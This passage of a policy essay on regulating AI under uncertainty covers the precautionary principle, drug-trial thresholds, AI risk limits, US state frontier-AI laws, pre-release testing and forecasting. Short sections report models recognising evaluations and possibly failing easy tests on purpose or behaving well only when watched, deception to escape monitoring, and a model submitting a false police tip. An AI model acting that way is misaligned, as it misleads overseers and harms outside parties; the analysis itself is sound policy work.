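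The 1976 decision on swine flu vaccination shows how hard this is in practice. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, describes how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill that January with a new strain resembling the 1918 influenza. One of them died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, so even if vaccination prevented only half of a similar loss, the program would break even at about a 7% chance of a pandemic.

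One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea because they thought that distributing the vaccine after such a sign would take too long. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the outbreaks became massive. The flu never returned. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the programme was an overreaction, given what scientists knew in 1976. But some useful information had arrived in time. British researchers had injected six volunteers with the virus and seen only minor symptoms, and monkeys had also become only mildly ill.

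### How strict a drug trial should be

The same reasoning applies to medicines, where the usual limit on the chance of a useless drug passing by luck is 2.5% for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would do patients the least harm overall.

They assumed that a drug either works or does nothing and has side effects. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 by combining deaths and disability in US health data, and they scored side effects at 0.07 for every drug. They also counted harm during the trial, both to patients who take a useless drug and to those outside the trial who wait for an effective one. Assuming that half of the drugs in trials work, they looked for the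 trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

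*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the final version of the study, gives false-positive limits of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% limit is therefore much too strict for a deadly disease without a good treatment, and slightly too lenient for a milder or more treatable one. Working backwards from the 2.5% limit, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that common trial designs using it would suit a mild disease with only about 15,000 to 25,000 patients.

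The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If 500 of 1,000 drugs worked, a 27.9% limit would pass about 140 useless drugs and 490 good ones. If only 100 worked, it would pass about 250 useless drugs and 99 good ones, so most approved drugs would do nothing. The best limit would then be stricter under the same method. Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted only harm to health, not the money patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs. Even so, the calculation is good evidence against a single standard of proof for every danger, because differences in disease severity alone change the best limit more than twentyfold.

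### The precautionary principle and its critics

Officials who act on incomplete evidence often invoke the precautionary principle, which has no single wording. The EU wrote it into REACH, its chemicals regulation. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but does not oblige anyone to act. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it called for precautions even where cause and effect were not fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

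The Rio wording does not require a cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that a measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a goal, whereas a cost-benefit analysis also asks whether the goal is worth the cost.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) made the principle easier to apply. Officials must start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and may act only if it gives reasonable grounds for concern. Any measure should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, review the measure as the science develops, and decide who has to produce the missing evidence. The Commission accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the right decision. It also rejects a general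 shift in the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, authorities may ask a producer to prove that a product is safe, but only case by case.

The Commission's measures have no fixed end date and last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk too high, whereas ESMA's bans lapse after three months. A measure without a deadline can become permanent if nobody does the research, so it matters who has to do it.

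The best-known criticism comes from Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He accepts the weak versions and thinks it sensible to spend money guarding against a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. He objects to the strong version, which he calls "literally paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so someone who had to avoid all unproven risks could neither adopt a rule nor reject one. Banning a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. Stopping nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but may mean burning more coal.

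Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is harmless, and worry most about dangers that easily come to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. Regulators could easily make these mistakes with AI. A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so a regulator who blocked it would have to consider the flaws that defenders would miss without it.

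Defenders of the principle have answered by stating when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposes choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under four conditions. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, the threats must be realistic, and the people deciding must care little about gains beyond the safe minimum. This rule avoids paralysis by comparing the worst cases on both sides. For AI, the last condition is the hardest to meet, because someone waiting for a treatment that AI might discover cares a great deal about the gains.

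David Resnik, another philosopher, asks only for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes a proof that the principle contradicts other requirements of rational choice, partly because the proof relies on an inadequate definition of the principle.

The break-even formula captures most of what is sensible in the weak version, since a 4% chance is far from scientific certainty. It also answers Sunstein's objection, because it counts the cost of the rule, including any new danger the rule creates.

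### How many alarms are false

If most alarms about new technologies turned out to be false, regulators would have a good reason to discount them. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for claims of unnecessary regulation in health and the environment and collected 88, mostly from critics of precaution. They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had restricted something and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist.

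| What they concluded | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones, silicone breast implants |
| Nobody had regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
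| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable because they include several of the best-established dangers of the last century. The four genuine false alarms also had some benefits. The saccharin scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme left the United States with a national system for monitoring disease.

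Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that an earlier version of their review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Their list of real risks includes the flavouring MSG, though many food scientists would dispute that it belongs there. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

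If a quarter of the 32 unclear cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would triple, from 4 to 12. The review also did not count rules that nobody complained about, so 4 in 88 is not the rate at which precautionary rules turn out to be mistakes. And false alarms may have been rare because regulators demanded a lot of evidence before acting, as American courts required for benzene and asbestos. A regulator who lowered the threshold to a 4% chance of harm should expect many more false alarms. With that threshold, the policy would still break even if up to 24 of every 25 rules proved unnecessary.

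The economist Talbot Page argued in the 1970s that missing an environmental danger usually costs far more than raising a false alarm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that such arguments assume that caution has no large opportunity costs and creates no significant new risks. Few substances are simply safe or dangerous, and the same is true of AI models, which may be harmless in one use and harmful in another.

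### Where the formula fails

The formula needs a probability, and sometimes nobody has a good estimate of it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Sunstein (2014) describes regulators who know the range of possible costs and benefits but not how likely each point in that range is. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* calls this a major blind spot in cost-benefit analysis, the method that has governed American rulemaking since 1981.

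A range of estimates may be enough. If experts' estimates for the class of AI systems run from 5% to 30%, all of them exceed 4% and the rule passes. If they run from 0.1% to 20%, some fall below 4% and others above it, so the official needs better forecasts or a different way to choose.

One alternative, minimax regret, doesn't use probabilities. The official picks the option with the smaller maximum regret. Adopting the rule for a safe class wastes *C*, or $200 million. Rejecting it for a dangerous class loses *rL* − *C*, or $4.8 billion, so the official adopts it. But this method favours the rule whenever *C* is less than half of *rL*, which is equivalent to assuming a 50% chance of danger. Gardiner's approach of avoiding the worst outcome is even more cautious. It favours the rule whenever *C* is less than *rL*, however unlikely the danger, so he has to require that threats be realistic.

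If the possible loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the break-even probability for the same rule falls to 1 in 125,000. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below such a number, and almost any rule would pass if its supporters could describe a large enough disaster. Opponents could describe disasters too, such as a pandemic that a delayed AI system would have stopped. The share of the loss that the rule prevents, *r*, then matters most, and it often has the least evidence behind it.

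Averages can also understate how much a society should pay to avoid ruin. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because losing a house would be far worse than paying a premium every year. For the same reason, a government may reasonably adopt a rule whose expected benefit is less than its cost, particularly if the country could not recover from the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

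Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Legal Planet gives the example of a regulation whose measurable costs exceed its benefits but which helps poor people. A similar problem arises when a developer's customers enjoy a model's benefits while strangers bear the risk of a cyberattack. Unlike a patient who takes a risky cancer drug, the strangers have not agreed to the risk and do not stand to gain from it. The developer could compensate them after a small accident but not after a deadly one. This is a good argument for a lower evidence threshold where the people at risk do not share the gains, but it does not establish how much lower.

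### Setting an acceptable level of risk

Some regulators fix the acceptable level of risk in advance. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. These upper limits protect people who do not share the gains from the activity. The regulator considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further precautions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

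In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. Engineers can't test a plane for billions of hours, but they can measure how often its parts fail. If a plane has three control systems that fail independently, each once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion.

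Estimates of accident risk can be very imprecise even for well-understood machines. A 1975 study put the risk of a serious American reactor accident at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year of operation, and left out some human errors. Four years later, operators' mistakes contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Risk is harder to estimate for AI, because developers have no list of parts with known failure rates and some users will deliberately look for weaknesses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a report on the OECD's AI policy site about discussions at the AI Action Summit, warns against copying the limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

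Several groups are trying to set limits for AI anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a risk threshold in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as an explicit limit on estimated risk, usually in terms of both likelihood and severity. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify and explain how these guide their decisions.

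The companies therefore choose how much risk is acceptable, although the European Commission wrote in 2000 that this was an "eminently political responsibility". A company that sets its own limit and estimates its own risk can make a dangerous model pass by raising the limit or lowering the estimate. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold, intentionally or not, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

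Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability but harder to evaluate reliably. They suggest that companies use a risk limit to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, then rely mainly on capability tests for decisions about particular models. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the risk limit. Relying on capability tests seems sensible while risk estimates are poor, because a test result is easier to check than a probability of catastrophe. But working out which capabilities would exceed the risk limit still depends on expert judgment.

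A newer proposal, *CENTRY* (2026), would give each AI system a "risk budget", with a limit for each component of its risk. It defines risk as the expected size of the harm. This lets regulators compare different dangers, but it treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people the same as one certain death. A regulator worried about catastrophes would therefore need a separate limit for them.

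Even if every model stays within its own risk limit, the combined risk can also be higher than anyone intended. At the pace of early 2026, seven major developers would make 46 flagship releases a year. If each release had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe from a year's releases would be about 37%. To keep the total to 1%, a regulator would have to limit the risk from each release to about 1 in 4,600, which is much smaller than anyone can yet measure reliably.

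## Requiring developers to produce the missing evidence

The company that built a model has most of the facts a regulator needs to estimate the model's risk. A process rule can require the company to record those facts and hand them over. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that do this for the most powerful AI models.

### Why ignorance favours process rules

Casper and colleagues treat ignorance as a reason to adopt process rules. The hypothetical $200 million safety rule, which breaks even at a 4% chance of danger, shows why. In that example, the government could first make developers run tests that would settle whether the class of AI systems is dangerous.

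An official who thinks the class has a 10% chance of being dangerous would adopt the rule without the tests, so the tests help only if the class is safe, by saving the rule's cost. That saving is worth $180 million on average (0.9 × $200 million). An official who puts the chance at 1% would reject the rule without the tests, so they help only if the class is dangerous, by leading to a rule with a net gain of $4.8 billion. That gain is worth $48 million on average (0.01 × $4.8 billion).

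| Estimated chance of danger | Decision without tests | Average value of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Reject the rule | $0.5 million |
| 1% | Reject the rule | $48 million |
| 4% | Undecided | $192 million |
| 10% | Adopt the rule | $180 million |
| 90% | Adopt the rule | $20 million |

The tests are worth most at 4%, where the safety rule itself is worth nothing on average. Evidence is most valuable to an official who could decide either way, and officials who are told to wait are usually in that position.

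These values assume that the results are clear and timely and that officials act on them. The tests must also be worth the money and time they take. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring developers to register large models practically negligible, because at worst some companies would fill in forms unnecessarily. That reasoning is fair for registration, but less so for outside testing that delays a release by months.

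### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for AI rules, none of which requires a government to prove a particular danger first. One is for the government to set up an institute that studies risks, tests systems and collects good practices.

Eight of the proposals concern what developers record about their most capable models. A developer would register each model with the government, even one it never plans to release. It would document the model's intended uses, its own risk assessments, its plans for reducing the risks, its security, its computing resources and any procedure for shutting the model down. An independent party would also assess the risks and describe what access it had.

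Three more goals apply after a model's release. Developers would report regularly on how people use the model and what effects that use has, label AI-generated content so that investigators can trace it, and report serious incidents promptly.

The other three are meant to stop the paperwork from becoming a formality. The public would get redacted copies of the documents, and the authorities would get full ones. The law would protect employees who report violations. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, so a developer that tested much less than its rivals would struggle to show that it had been careful. Besides producing evidence, this comparison would make it easier to win a lawsuit against a careless developer.

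Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that all this is too burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. That answers the objection for those three companies but does little to answer it for a small developer without a safety team. This is one reason the American state laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

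Another objection is that the information will lead to tighter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, the evidence will have persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. But politicians do not always wait for the evidence. In September 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office, more than three months before developers had to report anything to it. She said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Officials can also misread the evidence, because the number of recorded incidents will rise when a reporting duty begins, even if AI is causing no more harm than before.

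### What has changed since February 2025

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against the 15 goals they had proposed. The EU fully met nine, and no other jurisdiction met more than three.

| | Goals fully met, February 2025 | What has changed or needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
| Brazil | 3 | The scores treated a bill as law, but only the Senate had passed it |
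| China | 3 | Detailed rules on labelling AI content took effect in September 2025 |
| South Korea | 3 | Its AI law took effect in January 2026, with a grace period before fines |
| Canada | 1 | The bill behind its four partial scores had already died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued |
| United Kingdom | 1 | It still has a testing institute but no law |
| United States | 1 | Three states have passed laws on frontier models |

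The United States has changed most. Together, the state laws now at least partly cover nine of the 15 goals for the companies they apply to, including incident reports, published risk assessments and, in Illinois, outside audits. The federal testing institute, which Casper and colleagues feared might close, remains open under a new name.

### What the new laws make developers report

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two. For New York, the table relies on the State Senate's *Responsible AI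 Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, it relies on the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the engrossed bill, the version that one chamber sent to the other.

| Law | What developers report | To whom and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents and, from large developers, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering an incident | Large developers' safety frameworks, a report on each new model and, from 2027, a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
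| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred | The same, with yearly summaries from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours | The same, with yearly summaries by 2029, plus a redacted audit report |
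| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Evaluations, risk assessments and serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | A summary of the training data; companies that sign the Code of Practice also publish summaries of safety documents where needed |

All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, the Code of Practice defines "without undue delay" as within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

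The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophe, which the states define much as the FRONTIER Act does. It also covers a loss of control or a theft of model weights, but only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would therefore not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice is better on this point because its signatories promise to report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, within five days.

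The public also sees little of what the states collect, because all three exempt incident reports from public-records laws and publish only anonymised totals. Some secrecy is justified, because a company will be more candid if its report cannot appear in the next day's news. But American aviation shows that regulators can publish more without naming anyone. Pilots and controllers send confidential accounts of safety problems to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the individual accounts in a database. Researchers can learn much more from those accounts than from a yearly total, especially when the total may be two or three.

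Splitting the reports among several states makes patterns harder to spot. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York is still building its capacity. Its oversight office has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Stan reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws, so Congress could end these state efforts.

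The Illinois audit is the only one of these state duties that brings an outside reviewer into the company. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor then judges whether the company complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The penalty for a first violation of the Illinois law is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

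### What tests before release can show

Tests before release produce evidence earliest, but good tests can be expensive. EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity. To justify requiring a test, a regulator has to show that the test provides useful information about the risk, that no equally informative test is less burdensome, and that the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

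One recommendation is to start with cheap tests and move to demanding ones only when the results are worrying or unclear. For example, one cybersecurity test shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to find flaws in real software, so testing can stop. Success shows little, because attackers get no such hints, so the model moves on to more realistic tests. Suppose the easy test costs $20,000 per model and a realistic one costs $1 million. If 40 of 50 models fail the easy test, the whole programme costs $11 million, compared with $50 million for giving every model the realistic test.

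Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to compare how informative two tests are, so regulators will still have to use judgment. Their approach also assumes that when a model fails a test, it was making a real effort. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each type, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

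A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that does could fail the easy test on purpose and never face the harder ones, or behave well only when checked. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring tests built from records of real use, and by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release.

### What controlled studies can show

Testing a model on its own cannot show whether the model makes a person more dangerous. Researchers can measure that with a trial like those for medicines. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing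 a virus.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or roughly four people against five. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

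The study is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller, still serious effect, because so few people in either group finished. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. The models tested were also more than six months old when the results appeared. A regulator who relied on such trials would need to commission them regularly and say in advance how large an effect would matter.

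### What use data and incident reports can show

Once a model is on sale, its developer can collect data on how people use it that no laboratory study could provide. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. No outside researcher could have produced this number, but it does not show whether ChatGPT helped those people, harmed them or made no difference, because any large population includes many people in distress. Finding out would require a comparison group or records that follow the same people over time. A developer that publishes its model's weights usually has no usage data like this, because people run the model on their own computers.

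Incident reports show that something can go wrong, and sometimes how, but a developer can report only what it notices. The reports are good for finding rare and distinctive harms, such as the clotting disorder after COVID-19 vaccination, but not for measuring common ones. Bommasani and colleagues add that existing agencies could often act on the reports with powers they already have.

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company did not find out for about two months. In October it disclosed the case, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After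 Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Conditions for detection were nearly ideal, because the company was running its own model and could examine what it had done. An ordinary customer's AI agent could do the same thing with nobody checking. The state laws would not have helped, because the tip injured nobody and so was not a critical safety incident. Even if it had been, the deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, so New York's 72 hours would have begun two months late. A duty to report incidents should therefore come with a duty to look for them, such as by regularly checking what AI agents have done on outside websites.

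### Companies that record less

Requiring a company to report what it discovers can give it a reason not to look. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers already advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing. In one example, an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault and so creates evidence for a future lawsuit. The fear is reasonable, since in 1981 a California appeals court upheld damages against Ford over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, after the jury had seen evidence from Ford's own crash tests.

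Under voluntary disclosure, a company can publish the flattering results and leave out the rest. Casper and colleagues would require every large developer to keep the same records and let outsiders examine them, so that a company gains nothing by staying ignorant. The state laws do part of this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish summaries, and make no materially false statements about them. Developers that redact a published document must keep the full version for five years. Whistleblowers can reveal results that a developer hid, but the developer still chooses which tests to run and can avoid unfavorable results by not running a test.

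### When the defendant holds the proof

Courts can also order companies to produce evidence, but only if a case gets far enough. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) studied disputes over AI and similar software and found many that stalled early. To see a company's records, a claimant usually has to explain why they matter, which is hard to do without having seen them.

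Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and in 21 the court refused to order disclosure. In a 2015 California case, the judges thought published descriptions of the method were enough. In 2021 a New Jersey court disagreed, noting that the program's developer had co-written six of the seven studies offered to show that it worked.

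The New Jersey defendant benefited from evidence from someone else's earlier case, which involved a similar program called FST. A federal judge had made New York's authorities disclose FST's code, and an audit had found that the program left out some of the DNA data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nothing in the published method had revealed this.

Sometimes the records no longer exist. Each day, Canadian immigration officials deleted the spreadsheets they used to process visa applications, so an applicant who challenged a refusal could not see them. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, its lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching the training data on computers that OpenAI provided, then lost much of that work when data on one machine disappeared. Each side blamed the other. The court later ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats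 that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the objection has some merit because those users had not agreed to become part of a lawsuit.

Cen and colleagues suggest that judges ask what a claimant needs to prove and then look for the least sensitive way to provide it. For example, a company that won't hand over source code might let an expert run supervised tests. This approach would help most where the company still has the version of the model that caused the harm, so a rule on how long developers must keep old models and logs may matter more than any new legal test.

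The state laws give injured people little direct help. New York and Illinois let only the attorney general sue for violations (Illinois General Assembly text), and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Someone harmed by a frontier model might never learn that the developer had reported the incident, and would still need a judge to order the company to hand over its records.

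## Using forecasts as grounds for a rule

Test results and incident reports describe AI models that already exist. A law can take years to pass, so legislators also have to estimate what later models will be able to do. Governments have based binding rules on forecasts before, to protect the ozone layer and to decide how much capital banks must hold.

### What makes a forecast usable

Nobody can check the claim that "AI will soon help criminals make weapons", because "help" and "soon" are undefined. A usable forecast needs a question that a stranger could settle from the evidence, a date for settling it and a probability. One 2025 survey asked 421 people how likely OpenAI was to raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating, according to Epoch AI's *How well did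 forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so a 30% forecast isn't bad just because the event happened. A regulator needs a record of many forecasts to judge a forecaster. If the record is well calibrated, about 70% of the events the forecaster called 70% likely will have happened. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million settled contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and found that the prices were very well calibrated overall. But it also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

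The usual way to score a record is the Brier score, which *Automated Oracle* gives as

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people answer three questions about the coming year.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
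| Will a model pass a certain hacking test? | Yes | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Will a developer report a critical incident? | No | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Will a developer withdraw a model? | No | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.047** | **0.25** | **0.272** |

Ana's score is (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 3. Carl was almost exactly right on two questions but scored worse than Ben, who gave no information, because confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Exaggerating also makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely but reports *q* expects a score of 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest, and so best, when *q* is 0.7. On ForecastBench, a public test, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) score about 0.096 and the general public about 0.121.

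### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Losing ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer. The US National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984.

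In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators relied on models of what would happen if CFC use kept growing. Nobody had yet shown that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer over the populated parts of the world. British scientists had reported in 1985 that more than a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, but researchers still disagreed about the cause, and the negotiators largely set that finding aside.

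Confirmation came within months. Research flights over Antarctica that same September found that ozone fell where reactive chlorine rose. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had declined by 1.7–3% since 1969. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The models identified the cause correctly but missed the Antarctic hole because they left out reactions on ice clouds. If governments had waited for the models to settle, they would have acted on the hole only after it had grown.

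The ozone precedent is less encouraging for AI than it looks. Chemists disagreed about how much ozone chlorine would destroy, but they understood the mechanism because they had measured it in the laboratory. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model's abilities lead to harm.

### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test uses a hypothetical scenario rather than a forecast. In early 2009 American regulators tested how the 19 largest bank companies would cope with a deeper recession. They projected losses of about $600 billion and told ten of the companies to raise a combined $75 billion or so in capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The scenario was meant to be pessimistic, but it assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% that year, and the actual average was 9.3%.

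Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used these tests to set each large bank's capital requirement. It estimates how far the bank's capital would fall in a severe recession, adds a year of dividends and requires that much on top of a 4.5% minimum. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets, and its dividends come to 0.5%, it must hold at least 8% (4.5 + 3 + 0.5).

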